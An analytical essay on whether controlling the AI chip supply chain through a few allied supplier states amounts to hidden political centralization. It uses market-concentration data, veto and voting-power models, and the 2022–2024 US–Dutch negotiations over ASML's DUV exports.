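# Control of AI Chip Supply by a Few Allied States: Is It Hidden Political Centralization?

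## The chip supply chain and the dispute over who governs through it

Companies train and run the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems on specialized chips, installed by the tens of thousands in large data centres. The processing power of these chips is called *compute*. Very few firms can make the chips, and the designs, machines and factories needed to make them are mostly in the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Each of these is a *supplier state* because its government has legal power over companies that control a hard-to-replace stage of production. Germany and the United Kingdom are lesser supplier states. Every other state is an *outside state*, regardless of its wealth or its relations with the suppliers.

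*Compute governance* means steering AI by controlling or monitoring access to compute. Supplier states already practise one form of it by restricting which chips and chipmaking machines may go to China. Some proposals would use the same supply chain to govern dangerous AI worldwide. They appeal partly because they would keep AI safe while leaving authority with several governments, without requiring a world government. Critics answer that a small group of suppliers would then write the rules for everyone else. Both sides start from the same facts about how chips are made.

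### The making of an AI chip

Nvidia, the Californian company that leads the market, designs its processors and leaves the manufacturing to others. According to Clingendael's *How AI Chips Became a Tool of Global Power* (2025), an article from a Dutch institute for international relations, Nvidia first developed them for video games, and they turned out to suit the heavy arithmetic of AI. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, covers Nvidia and four rivals: Google, Amazon and AMD in the United States, and Huawei in China. The chips these five companies design make up the large majority of the world's AI compute.

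Designers also license ready-made circuit blocks. According to Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, American firms have 52 per cent of that market and Arm, a British company with a Japanese owner, has 43 per cent. Arm is one reason to count the United Kingdom among the lesser suppliers.

A modern chip holds billions of transistors, too many to place by hand, so engineers use electronic design automation (EDA), software that turns a description of what the chip should do into a layout that a factory can print. Two American firms, Cadence and Synopsys, and Germany's Siemens supply most of it. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, forecast a joint share of 75 per cent for 2025, while *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026) puts it above 85 per cent. Part of the gap may arise because the higher figure includes Ansys, a maker of simulation software that Synopsys bought in July 2025.

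The layout then goes onto photomasks, which work roughly like stencils. A lithography machine projects the pattern from the mask onto a silicon disc called a wafer, layer by layer. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds machines that print with it. Haydn Belfield and Shin-Shin Hua, in Verfassungsblog's *Compute and Antitrust* (2022), compare the precision of advanced lithography to shining a laser pointer from the Moon and hitting a thumb. The previous generation of machines uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, and ASML competes with Japan's Nikon and Canon to make them. DUV machines still matter because China's SMIC reportedly used them to make the fairly advanced chips in Huawei's 5G phones.

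Between exposures, other machines coat the wafer with light-sensitive resist, deposit thin films and etch away whatever the pattern leaves unprotected. The American firms Applied Materials and Lam Research dominate much of the market for these machines, and the Japanese firms Tokyo Electron and Screen dominate most of the rest. By Lin's count, Japan also supplied 53 per cent of advanced photomasks and the United States 40 per cent. These figures are based on industry data from around 2021, though Lin expected no dramatic changes in newer data.

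Chipmakers install all this equipment in fabrication plants, or fabs. Companies that make chips to other firms' designs are called foundries. The largest is TSMC in Taiwan, which makes chips for Nvidia and AMD. TSMC took 72.5 per cent of all foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, followed by Samsung with 5.9 per cent and SMIC with 5.4 per cent, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). TSMC's share is even higher for the most advanced chips. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a study from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that customers have booked TSMC's newest production lines through 2028 and that a new fab takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer.

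An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that feed data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Firms' shares of this market can change quickly. The Korea Herald's *Samsung narrows gap with SK hynix in HBM market in Q2* (2026) reports that SK hynix's share of revenue fell from 58 to 50 per cent in a single quarter, while Samsung's rose from 21 to 33 per cent. Both companies are South Korean, so the relevant figure for a question about states is their joint share, which rose from 79 to 83 per cent.

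The last step is advanced packaging, which joins the processor and memory on a single base. Nearly every major AI chip uses TSMC's packaging method, according to CNAS, so Taiwan leads in both the first and last stages of manufacturing itself.

| Stage | Leading firm and its state | Share | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip design | Nvidia, United States | up to 84% | Clingendael, 2025 |
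| Design software | Cadence, United States | 32% (Synopsys 30%) | TrendForce, forecast for 2025 |
| EUV lithography | ASML, Netherlands | 100% | Clingendael, 2025 |
| Resist-processing tools | Tokyo Electron and Screen, Japan | 96% | Lin, data from about 2021 |
| Plasma deposition tools | Applied Materials and Lam Research, United States | 91% | Lin, data from about 2021 |
| Fabrication of the most advanced chips | TSMC, Taiwan | about 90% | CNAS, 2026 |
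| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix, South Korea | 50% | The Korea Herald, second quarter of 2026 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, Taiwan | nearly every major AI chip | CNAS, 2026 |

A government's power over the supply chain depends on whether buyers could replace its country's sellers, not on market share alone. Singapore has 98 per cent of the market for one class of assembly tools, and an Austrian firm has 83 per cent of the market for machines that bond wafers together, yet neither country usually appears in accounts of who controls AI chips. Lin gives the example of wafer handlers, 88 per cent of which come from Japan, although the technology is fairly simple and five other countries already produce it. A *chokepoint* is a stage with so few sellers that losing them would stop the stages after it, and EUV lithography is the clearest example.

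The suppliers also depend on one another. TSMC could not make its best chips without ASML's EUV machines, ASML relies on the few chipmakers that buy those machines, and Nvidia would have little to sell without TSMC. No supplier state could currently produce an advanced AI chip alone.

### Why governments reach for chips

The usual legal tool is the *export licence*, a government's permission to sell a controlled good abroad. The government publishes a list of controlled goods, and a company must apply for a licence before shipping one to a restricted destination, stating what it is selling, to whom and for what use. Officials can approve the application, refuse it or attach conditions. The United States imposed broad export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment for China in October 2022. The Netherlands and Japan introduced their own in 2023, the Netherlands after talks with Washington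 about what ASML could sell. The United States also applies its controls to some goods that foreign companies make abroad with American technology, under the foreign direct product rule.

A licensing system can redirect chips even when no official refuses a licence. CNAS reports that in March 2026, uncertainty over the rules stalled Nvidia's sales of its H200 chip to China. Nvidia moved the factory capacity it had reserved at TSMC to a newer chip, which OpenAI, Google and other American firms had already ordered. CNAS, which favours strict controls on China, concludes that scarcity gives the United States greater leverage. The episode supports that conclusion, at least while chips are scarce.

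A government could in principle license inputs to AI other than chips. The founding statement of the case for choosing chips is *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a long report by nineteen authors from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities. Belfield and Hua had made a shorter version of the argument two years earlier, for competition lawyers. *Computing Power* compares compute with the other ingredients of AI (data, algorithms and skilled people) and with the trained model, which is a very large file of numbers called weights. It argues that compute has four properties that make it easier to govern.

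One is *detectability*. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips in a building that can cover several football fields and draws as much power as a town, whereas an algorithm fits on a memory stick. By one estimate, only about 140 data centres of the largest class existed in 2023. A government could still hide a data centre underground, and finding the building does not reveal what the computers inside are doing.

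*Excludability* means that the holder of a chip can keep others from using it. Two people cannot run different computations on the same capacity at the same time, but anyone with a published paper or a set of model weights can share a copy at almost no cost and keep the original. Export controls on ideas tend to fail, as they did when the American government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

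Chips are also *quantifiable*, since officials can count them and each has a known speed. Epoch AI converts different models into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as about 2.3 million H100s. Chips seem harder to count from outside a data centre than from inside. Companies do not consistently disclose their sales, and most of Epoch AI's estimates have an uncertainty range that spans a factor of about two. A licensing office also cannot easily tell where a chip ends up. CNAS wants chips that can report their location, because without some check of this kind nobody can confirm that a buyer has not passed them on.

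The fourth property is *supply-chain concentration*, which strengthens the other three because a regulator can watch a handful of sellers far more easily than every buyer. Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four. They give data and algorithms no "high" ratings and trained models only one, for concentration, because so few organizations produce the best models. These ratings are their own judgements, but they are plausible, and later events have given little reason to reverse them.

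The report describes three ways governments could use this control. They could see who is building what, for instance through an international chip registry, decide who receives compute, and enforce rules, perhaps with chips that stop working when a digital licence expires. One speculative scheme would require several parties to approve the largest training runs, so that any one of them could veto a run. Sastry and colleagues say this could spread power, because no single actor could proceed alone, but it could also give each party with a veto enormous power. Much of the dispute over the supplier states is about this same tension.

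The allied states' control may not last. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability, so limiting chips gradually stops restricting older capabilities, even while the newest ones still require huge clusters. Denying chips to a country also gives it a reason to build its own industry, as China is doing.

### The warning in the founding paper

Sastry and colleagues warn that giving central authorities more power over large concentrations of compute would centralize control over "an increasingly crucial economic and political resource". They note that companies might capture the regulators. Their more fundamental concern is that centralized power has a long record of entrenching inequality, suppressing dissent and making bad economic decisions. They therefore recommend that governments leave small-scale computing alone and add procedural safeguards to the controls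 they do impose.

The paper's main text describes control over computation as "fairly widely distributed" at the starting point, but a footnote adds that the supply chain for AI chips and large data centres is "extremely concentrated". The footnote also says that compute providers did not seem to use that position for political or ideological purposes, though perhaps they would in future.

The reassuring half of that description has become less accurate for AI compute. Epoch AI calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The 2024 text was describing computation in general, and it estimates that data-centre AI chips were fewer than one in 400,000 of the chips produced in 2022. But those AI chips are the ones that compute governance would cover.

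The harms the paper lists fall mainly on a government's own companies and citizens, but the dispute over the supplier states is about people who live under other governments.

### The dispersal claim and the counterclaim

Supporters of governing AI through the supply chain can argue that dangerous AI needs chips no state can make alone. Any lasting scheme to ration those chips, or to attach safety conditions to them, therefore requires the cooperation of several governments, each with its own voters, courts and commercial interests. If one government tries to abuse the system, another can withhold its cooperation. Supporters can add that export law already exists in all of these states, so nobody has to create a world authority and hope it stays benign. Their conclusion, called the *dispersal claim* here, is that control through the chip supply chain keeps political authority spread over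 several states.

This is a serious argument, and some of what Sastry and colleagues say supports it. They warn that a joint international AI laboratory, by centralizing control in a single organization, could make it easier for an oppressive or illegitimate government to monopolize the technology. If the alternative is control by a single organization, five separate governments look much safer.

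The counterclaim accepts the facts about production but denies that they settle who holds authority. Dividing the supply chain among several states protects those states, but roughly 190 others hold no comparable part of it. If the suppliers act together, it makes little difference to the rest whether one government or five make the decisions. On this view, outside states would receive the most important resource of the century on terms they did not write and could not appeal. The suppliers would function as a central authority without having to justify one, and such a system may be harder to resist than an open world government, which would at least have a charter and a seat for every state.

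Critics seldom lay the argument out step by step. It comes apart into six premises, which the following sections test in this order:

1. Authority spread among suppliers is not authority spread across the world.
2. The suppliers do not decide independently. One of them, the United States, can put heavy pressure on the others.
3. They act as one body, a *supplier club* that coordinates its export decisions, and they do so largely out of public view.
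4. They make rules for others and do not merely decline to sell.
5. Outside states cannot do without them.
6. Those outside states have not consented.

The conclusion is that governing AI through chips amounts to hidden *political centralization*, the gathering of power to make binding decisions into fewer hands. (The gathering of production into fewer factories is a different thing, and nobody disputes that it has happened.)

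Critics need only one of premises 2 and 3 to argue that "a few governments" amount to "one centre", since either American pressure or willing coordination would be enough to make the governments act together. But the two premises support somewhat different complaints. A critic who relies entirely on American pressure is objecting to the power of one state, and the allies then look more like subjects of that power than accomplices in it.

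Premises 4 and 5 concern the kind of power the suppliers have. The argument works only if the suppliers are issuing something like commands to buyers who have nowhere else to go. A shop that turns away a customer does not thereby govern him, and he can ignore the shop's conditions if he can buy from another one.

Power can be centralized with the agreement of everyone under it, as when member states hand a decision to a common institution. Premise 6, on consent, therefore bears on whether outside states have a grievance, not on whether power is centralized. A defender of the suppliers could accept the first five premises and still dispute the sixth. Chips for Peace, a 2024 proposal by the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe, one of Sastry's co-authors, partly supports such a defence by offering outside states a share of AI's benefits if they accept safety rules.

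## When authority counts as dispersed, and among whom

Checking whether authority is dispersed requires specifying the decision and the group that shares authority over it. A company's five directors can share power evenly while its thousand employees have no say.

Authority over a decision is *dispersed* among a group if no member can make that decision alone and each member's agreement, given directly or through a representative, makes a difference in at least some cases. Authority can therefore be dispersed among the five supplier states without being dispersed across the world. It can also be dispersed for one decision, such as granting a country access to chips, and concentrated for another, such as denying that access.

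### Factories, firms and governments

Many more places help make chips than have any power over who gets them. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites OECD figures showing that chipmaking involves more than a thousand process steps and that some chips require as many as 500 specialized chemicals. Helping to make chips gives a state power over the supply chain only if buyers cannot replace what that state supplies.

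Economists measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. They square each seller's percentage share and add the results, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal sellers score 1,000. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated when its score is above 1,800. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applied the index to each layer of the AI industry and found about 1,150 for the use of leading models, 2,030 for chip design software, 8,100 for advanced packaging and 10,000 for EUV lithography.

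Those scores measure concentration among firms, and concentration among countries can be much higher. The organizations that produce leading models score only about 490 when Akimitsu counts them individually, equivalent to some twenty equal developers. They score about 5,500 when grouped by country, equivalent to fewer than two equal countries, because nearly all of them are American or Chinese. The market for high-bandwidth memory scores about 3,900 by firm and 7,200 by country, based on shares for the second quarter of 2026 and counting the 17 per cent outside South Korea as belonging to the American firm Micron. A buyer can use the competition between SK hynix and Samsung to negotiate on price, but both companies need export permission from the South Korean government.

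A firm's power also differs in kind from its government's. The firm sets prices, chooses among customers and decides how much to build. The government can forbid a sale, and the firm cannot overrule it, but a licence does not usually oblige the firm to sell. Each sale therefore needs both the firm's agreement and the government's permission. Firms mostly want to sell, so permission is usually harder to get, except in a shortage. Nvidia's switch of factory capacity away from the H200, for example, was the company's own decision, though uncertainty about government rules prompted it.

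The dispersal claim is about governments, so the rest of this section counts governments and treats each as able to control its own firms.

### What a veto is worth

A *veto* is the power to stop a decision alone, but not to make it alone. *Veto Players* (Tsebelis, 2002) builds a general theory of political institutions on this idea. A *veto player* is anyone who must agree before existing policy can change. The theory predicts that large changes become harder as the number of veto players grows and their preferences diverge. Tsebelis does not call this good or bad, since people who dislike the existing policy will want a system that can change it quickly.

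The effect of the suppliers' vetoes depends on the default policy. If chips flowed freely until all five suppliers agreed to restrict them, each supplier's veto would protect the buyer's access. National export law is closer to an arrangement in which chips flow only if all five agree, because each government can refuse a licence on its own authority for the goods it controls. When every stage of the supply chain is necessary, authority to grant access is dispersed among the suppliers, but authority to deny it is not, because any one of the five can block access alone.

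Counting vetoes can also mislead. Suppose the United States, Japan and the Netherlands set a common level of strictness for chip exports, from 0 (free sale) to 10 (a complete ban), and the current level is 5. The United States would like 8, Japan 7 and the Netherlands 6, and each accepts any level closer to its own preference than 5 is. The Netherlands will accept anything between 5 and 7, and Japan anything between 5 and 9. Every change that satisfies the Dutch also satisfies the Japanese, so Japan's veto has no effect. Tsebelis calls this *absorption*. If South Korea and Taiwan joined with preferences anywhere between 6 and 8, the number of vetoes would rise from three to five, but the possible outcomes would stay the same.

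The outcome also depends on which government is the *agenda setter*, the one that can make a take-it-or-leave-it proposal. If the United States proposes, it will choose a level just under 7, the strictest the Dutch will accept. If the Netherlands proposes, it will choose 6. The Dutch veto helps foreign buyers here because it prevents a jump to 8, but the preferences of a buyer who wants 0 don't affect either proposal.

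Tsebelis traces the contrast between vetoing and acting to the Roman historian Livy, who described the tribunes of the common people as having "only the right of protesting by their veto" while their opponents held executive power. Livy thought this left the common people without an equal share in government, and states outside the group that controls AI chip supply have less power than the tribunes did.

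### The suppliers as a voting body

*A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954), by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik, introduced a standard measure of power in a voting body. They worried that a legislature's rules could hide a bias in power that its designers had neither intended nor noticed.

If the members of a committee join the supporters of a proposal one at a time, in random order, one member's arrival turns a losing coalition into a winning one. That member is *pivotal*. A member's *Shapley-Shubik index* is the share of all possible orderings in which that member is pivotal. The members' indices add up to 1.

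Suppose that an outside state gets chips only if all five suppliers permit it. The five can join a coalition in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders. Because all five must agree, the last to join is always pivotal. Each supplier comes last in 24 of the 120 orders, so its index is 24/120, or 1/5. The outside state's approval is neither necessary nor sufficient for the permission, so it is never pivotal and its index is 0. Koenig and Braeuninger (1998), who studied voting in the European Union's Council of Ministers, call a member in this position a *dummy player*. The state can still decide not to buy, but that gives it no power over whether the suppliers let it buy.

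The case most favourable to the dispersal claim has five equal suppliers and no leader. Suppose each supplier permits a given request with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The buyer needs all five to agree, so it gets its chips with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. If a single supplier made the whole chip, the probability would be 0.9, so adding suppliers with vetoes leaves the buyer less free.

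A similar effect occurs in pricing. Akimitsu cites Joseph Spengler's 1950 result that a chain of monopolies, each selling to the next, produces less and charges more than one monopoly that owns the whole chain. If the demand curve is a straight line and there are no production costs, one monopolist sells half of what buyers would take for free, and two in sequence sell a quarter.

Rival supply has the opposite effect. Suppose two complete chains exist, each with five suppliers, and neither needs anything from the other. Each chain refuses the buyer with probability 0.41. Both refuse with probability 0.41², or about 0.17, so the buyer has about a 0.83 probability of getting chips from at least one. If two rival states could each make the whole chip alone, this would rise to 0.99. The buyer's chances improve with each alternative source but fall with each additional approval required within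 a chain. China is trying to build a second chain, but the existing suppliers still have no full rival for the most advanced chips.

The five suppliers need not have equal power. Suppose that a decision requires the United States and any two of the other four. The United States is pivotal whenever it joins third, fourth or fifth, because at least two others have already joined. That happens in 72 of the 120 orders, so its index is 3/5. Another supplier is pivotal only if it joins third, after the United States and exactly one other. Each of the four does so in 12 orders and has an index of 1/10. If one state can get all the others to follow its choice, it is pivotal in every order and its index is 1.

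| Rule for granting access | Index of the United States | Index of each other supplier | Index of each outside state | Buyer's chance of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five suppliers must agree | 1/5 | 1/5 | 0 | 0.59 |
| The United States and any two others | 3/5 | 1/10 | 0 | 0.90 |
| The United States brings all the others along | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Either of two independent chains of five | 1/10 | 1/10 | 0 | 0.83 |

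In the first three rows, the buyer's chance of access rises as power becomes more concentrated in one capital. Equality among suppliers is separate from freedom for their customers, and a more equal group of suppliers may be harder to buy from.

The Shapley-Shubik index gives no information about the buyer's chances. Kurz and Napel, in *The roll-call interpretation of the Shapley value with dependent cooperation*, consider members who vote one after another in random order, each with the same probability of saying yes. A member's chance of casting the deciding vote equals its index, whatever the probability of a yes. If each supplier's probability of saying yes fell from 0.9 to 0.1, a buyer who needed all five would have one chance in 100,000 of getting their agreement, but each supplier's index would still be 1/5.

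### What the model leaves out

The political scientist William Riker explained in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* (1964) why this kind of index misses much of what people mean by power. The index describes who controls an outcome within a group. Because the shares always add up to 1, power can only pass between members and can never disappear. Other definitions describe power over somebody. The sociologist Georg Karlsson, for example, defined one person's power over another as the gap between the best and worst results the first can bring about for the second.

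Karlsson's definition fits the critics' complaint better. The buyer scores 1 for getting chips and 0 for getting none. In a single chain of five suppliers, the buyer's chance of getting chips is 0.66 if a given supplier says yes and 0 if it says no. With an independent second chain, the chance is 0.86 if that supplier says yes and 0.59 if it says no, so the difference the supplier can make shrinks from 0.66 to 0.27. If all five suppliers in a single chain act together, they can move the buyer's chance from 1 to 0.

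Felsenthal and Machover (2000), in *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, object to the Shapley-Shubik index on other grounds. They argue that it measures the share of a prize a member can expect for being on the winning side, rather than the member's influence over whether a proposal passes. For influence they prefer the Banzhaf measure, the probability that a member's vote decides the result when the others are as likely to vote yes as no. Under unanimity, a supplier is decisive only when the other four all vote yes, which has probability 1/16. Under the rule that requires the United States and two others, the probability is 11/16 for the United States and 3/16 for each of the rest. On this measure, unanimity leaves every supplier with little ability to get its own way, which supports the view that authority is dispersed, although outside states still score 0.

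Neither measure accounts for what governments want. Garrett and Tsebelis made this objection to power indices in 1999 and also objected that the indices ignore the details of procedure. Felsenthal and Machover reply that analysts can model complicated procedures by combining simpler voting games, but they concede the point about preferences. The omission is serious for chips because supplier governments share many allies and rivals, so their decisions are not independent. If all five always decided alike, the buyer's chance would be 0.9 instead of 0.59, but if one refused, all would. An average of 0.9 could also combine near-certainty for a close ally with almost no chance for an adversary.

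The model also leaves out bargaining. A government might drop its objection to an export rule in return for lower tariffs or military protection, so a formal veto could give a state a lot of bargaining power, or very little if it badly needs protection. Firms bargain too, by lobbying their governments and moving production, and in a shortage they choose which approved buyers to serve.

The assumption that all five must permit each sale is a simplification. A Dutch licence normally covers machines leaving the Netherlands, not finished chips leaving Taiwan. Dutch officials could stop a particular buyer only indirectly, by threatening the chipmaker's supply of machines or spare parts, whereas the American government claims power over many chips made abroad. The list of suppliers is also open to dispute. By Akimitsu's figures, China produces about 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, a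 metal used in some chips. It began requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024. China may therefore have its own veto further up the supply chain. That would not help a buyer in Kenya or Peru, because a sixth veto in series, at the same odds, would lower the buyer's chance from 0.59 to 0.53.

### How many people have no part in the decision

The United States has about 347 million people, Japan 123 million, South Korea 52 million, Taiwan 23 million and the Netherlands 18 million. Their combined population of about 563 million is roughly 7 per cent of the world's 8.2 billion people. Adding Germany and the United Kingdom raises the share to just under 9 per cent. The remaining nine-tenths of the world's people live under governments whose index is 0.

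People often criticize the United Nations Security Council for concentrating power. Gonit Sora's *Is it me, or is "Veto" starting to sound really good* gives each of the five permanent members a Shapley-Shubik power index of 19.6 per cent, which leaves about 2 per cent for the ten elected members combined. That is close to the distribution in the supplier example. But the permanent members include China and govern about a quarter of humanity, and other states can stand for election to the remaining seats. A supplier club that decided by unanimity would concentrate voting power about as much as the Security Council does, while representing far fewer people.

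Some supporters of a small coalition accept that it would not represent most of the world. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work-in-progress note from the research group Forethought, proposes that a coalition of democracies build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, along with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are part of the chip supply chain. The note calls the group "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" but says it may be the only feasible alternative to one country deciding everything.

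The voting rules show that having many members does not necessarily disperse authority. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, and most decisions would need only a simple majority, so its index on those decisions would be 1 and every other member's would be 0. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). The United States could block these decisions but could not pass them alone. Forethought intends this arrangement, which it describes as letting the United States run matters day to day while other countries influence a small number of important choices. That may be a sensible compromise, but one government would still control ordinary decisions.

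### What several vetoes can prevent

The dispersal side has a good reply. Its main fear is that one government or company will gain control of the most powerful AI and use it against everyone else. Needing every supplier's cooperation hurts the buyer, but it also protects against that danger. If each of five suppliers would go along with an abusive plan with probability 0.3, a plan that needs all of them succeeds with probability 0.3⁵, or about one in 400. A state that could make its own chips would not need their cooperation.

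*Thoughts on AGI and world government* suggests that if one country were pulling ahead, others could check it by threatening to withhold essential components for making semiconductors unless it gave them access to its models. Such a threat from the Netherlands or Japan could also protect people in outside states, even though they have no say in it. Forethought adds that a coalition of democracies is less likely to turn authoritarian than any single member, because each country will demand safeguards against the others disempowering it.

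This supports keeping the suppliers separate more than uniting them in a club. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* notes that outside threats become less likely once the leading project is a consortium of governments, which could include the entire semiconductor supply chain. The check is also weaker against a country that already has a large stock of chips. Cutting off new machines would slow the growth of American computing power, but existing data centres would keep running.

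Several vetoes also protect against some abuses better than others. A government that seeks conquest needs its partners to keep supplying it, and they can refuse. But a government that wants to favour its friends can deny everyone else licences for the goods it controls without anyone's agreement. The other suppliers could undo this favouritism only by replacing the stage of production that government controls, which they cannot do if that stage is a real chokepoint.

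The dispersal side can also argue that the suppliers would govern little. A licensing office for chips cannot tax people in other countries, police their streets or choose their leaders. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends a plan under which the United States and China would each know where all the chips are, against critics who think such regulation would require a world dictatorship. Governments already license many dangerous goods without ruling the countries that buy them. When critics call chip regulation "centralization", they can make a narrow power sound like a general one.

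That reassurance would weaken if more of life came to run on AI. Akimitsu argues that whoever controls an input that nobody else can supply also controls the output made from it. Today, an outside state without advanced chips can still pass its own laws and run its own schools. If its hospitals, factories and army came to depend on AI, the suppliers' authority over chips would affect much more of what its government does, even though their legal powers would be the same.

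## Whether each supplier state can decide for itself

Spreading vetoes across several governments disperses authority only if each can use its veto freely. Here, a government decides *independently* if it can make a different decision from its partners, put it into effect, and withstand their response. The critics' second premise is that the United States can put enough pressure on the other supplier states to prevent them from deciding independently.

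An independent Dutch government might sell China a machine that Washington wants to withhold, or stop supplying the factories that make American chips if Washington were abusing its lead in AI. Almost all the evidence concerns sales that Washington opposes, because no supplier has yet tried to cut the United States off.

### How American law applies to a Dutch machine

ASML assembles its lithography machines in the Dutch town of Veldhoven and needs a Dutch licence to export the controlled models. It may also need an American licence, because the US Commerce Department claims authority over many goods that foreign companies make outside the United States.

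One basis for this claim is the *de minimis rule*, under which a foreign-made product falls under American export law if controlled American parts and software make up more than a set share of its value. For most goods going to China, the threshold is 25 per cent. If a Dutch machine sells for €60 million and contains €6 million of controlled American parts, the American share is 10 per cent, so only the Dutch government has to approve its sale to China. If the Commerce Department lowers the threshold for such machines to zero, the same sale needs American approval too, even if the parts are worth only €600.

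The *foreign direct product rule* can cover a product with no American parts if the product is made directly from American technology or software, or in a factory whose main equipment is. In December 2024 the Commerce Department extended this rule to foreign chipmaking equipment that contains any American chip, counting a chip as American if American machines were used to make it. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a survey of export law from a Washington think tank, concludes that effectively every chip in the world now counts as American.

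Suppose a machine from the Dutch company ASML contains an ordinary control chip made in Taiwan. The factory etched the chip with a tool from the American company Lam Research, so the chip counts as American. Sending the machine to certain Chinese factories would therefore require an American licence, even if no American company sold ASML anything. But the Commerce Department exempted sales from the Netherlands and Japan, which had adopted their own controls. It did not exempt South Korea, although CSIS notes that it could if South Korea adopted equivalent controls.

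ASML depends on the United States for much more than a control chip. *Challenges to Chokepoints*, a study by Dylan, a Harvard researcher who used to lead policy work at the UK AI Security Institute, lists the main links. ASML's subsidiary Cymer builds the light source for EUV machines in San Diego. Another subsidiary develops inspection tools in San Jose, and ASML's largest research site outside Europe is in Connecticut. ASML makes its EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy, which paid for some of the early research.

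Because of these links, Washington can forbid Cymer to ship parts for machines bound for China, which is simpler than claiming authority over a Dutch machine. This is an ordinary control on an American export, and an ally would find it much harder to call an intrusion.

No allied government has a meaningful equivalent of the American foreign direct product rule. The Netherlands could in theory adopt one, and because ASML's machines print the circuits on nearly every advanced AI chip, it would give the Dutch government a say over most of Nvidia's sales. But such a rule would achieve little unless foreign companies feared the penalties. American penalties include large fines and prison terms, and a company that loses access to American parts may have nothing left to sell.

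### What the other suppliers can do under their own laws

Each of the other supplier states can restrict exports without American help. CSIS surveyed their laws as they stood in early 2025 and found that all of them can add chips and chipmaking machines to their own control lists. The Netherlands did so under Article 9 of the EU's export regulation, which lets a member state control extra goods for reasons of public security. Japan used a 1949 foreign trade law to require licences for 23 types of equipment.

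| State | Can it control extra goods? | Can it bar particular buyers? | Can it control goods made abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes, on broad security and foreign-policy grounds | Yes |
| Netherlands | Yes, under EU law | Only through sanctions | No |
| Japan | Yes | Mainly for weapons of mass destruction and some military uses | No |
| South Korea and Taiwan | Yes | Yes, within narrower limits than the United States | No |

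South Korea and Taiwan also have laws that restrict the transfer of industrial know-how to China. Taiwan has tightened its controls since CSIS's survey, adding Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted buyers in June 2025.

The allies' export control systems grew out of international agreements about weapons, above all the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members agree on a shared list of sensitive goods. Adding an item requires every member's consent, including Russia's, and CSIS estimates that it can take up to three years. Governments that want to act quickly on chips therefore have to act outside the agreement, as the Netherlands and Japan did in 2023.

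Japan's 2019 export restrictions on South Korea show how much the missing powers matter. In July of that year, Japan began to require individual licences for several chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed, including hydrogen fluoride. This was about as independent as a supplier's decision can be, since Japan was restricting another American ally. But Japan had no rule for goods that its companies made abroad, and Japanese firms moved production to their subsidiaries in South Korea, according to a World Bank analysis cited by CSIS. The United States could have closed that gap with its foreign direct product rule.

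The allies have the legal power to refuse a sale, though companies can sometimes get around it. They lack the power to control goods outside their own territory, which the United States uses routinely. CSIS adds that weak laws don't explain everything. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan used powers they already had, and they could have used them earlier if they had wanted to.

### The negotiations over DUV machines, 2022 to 2024

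The Netherlands had kept ASML's EUV machines out of China since 2019. The later dispute was about DUV immersion machines, which print through a thin layer of water and can make chips down to about the 7-nanometre node.

In October 2022, the United States restricted 11 types of American chipmaking equipment and asked its allies to introduce similar controls. Liesje Schreinemacher, then the Dutch trade minister, replied in November that Washington could not simply impose such changes, "because the Americans need us too." President Biden raised the matter with Prime Minister Mark Rutte at the White House in January 2023. Later that month, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, reached a deal with the Dutch that neither government published.

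The Dutch government announced plans for an export rule in March 2023, issued it in June and began to enforce it in September. The rule required a licence to export ASML's most precise DUV immersion machines, those with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less. Overlay is the error in placing one layer of the pattern on top of another. The government then granted licences that let ASML keep shipping some of these machines until January 2024.

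Chinese chipmakers used the time to stock up. ASML reportedly shipped 21 DUV machines to China in October 2023 and 16 in November. China's share of ASML's total sales rose from 14 per cent in 2022 to 29 per cent in 2023. Its share of DUV immersion sales rose from 26 per cent to 45 per cent in the same period and reached 70 per cent in 2024. Other suppliers also benefited. A Financial Times analysis cited by CSIS found that China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, and that most of it came from the Netherlands and Japan.

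The US government objected to the continuing shipments. In October 2023 it set the de minimis threshold at zero for less precise DUV immersion machines (those with an overlay between 1.50 and 2.4 nanometres) bound for factories that make advanced chips. The rule covered older ASML models that the Dutch government had chosen not to control. In November, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo confronted ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, and Rutte reportedly reprimanded him. The Dutch government revoked the licences for the newer models in January 2024.

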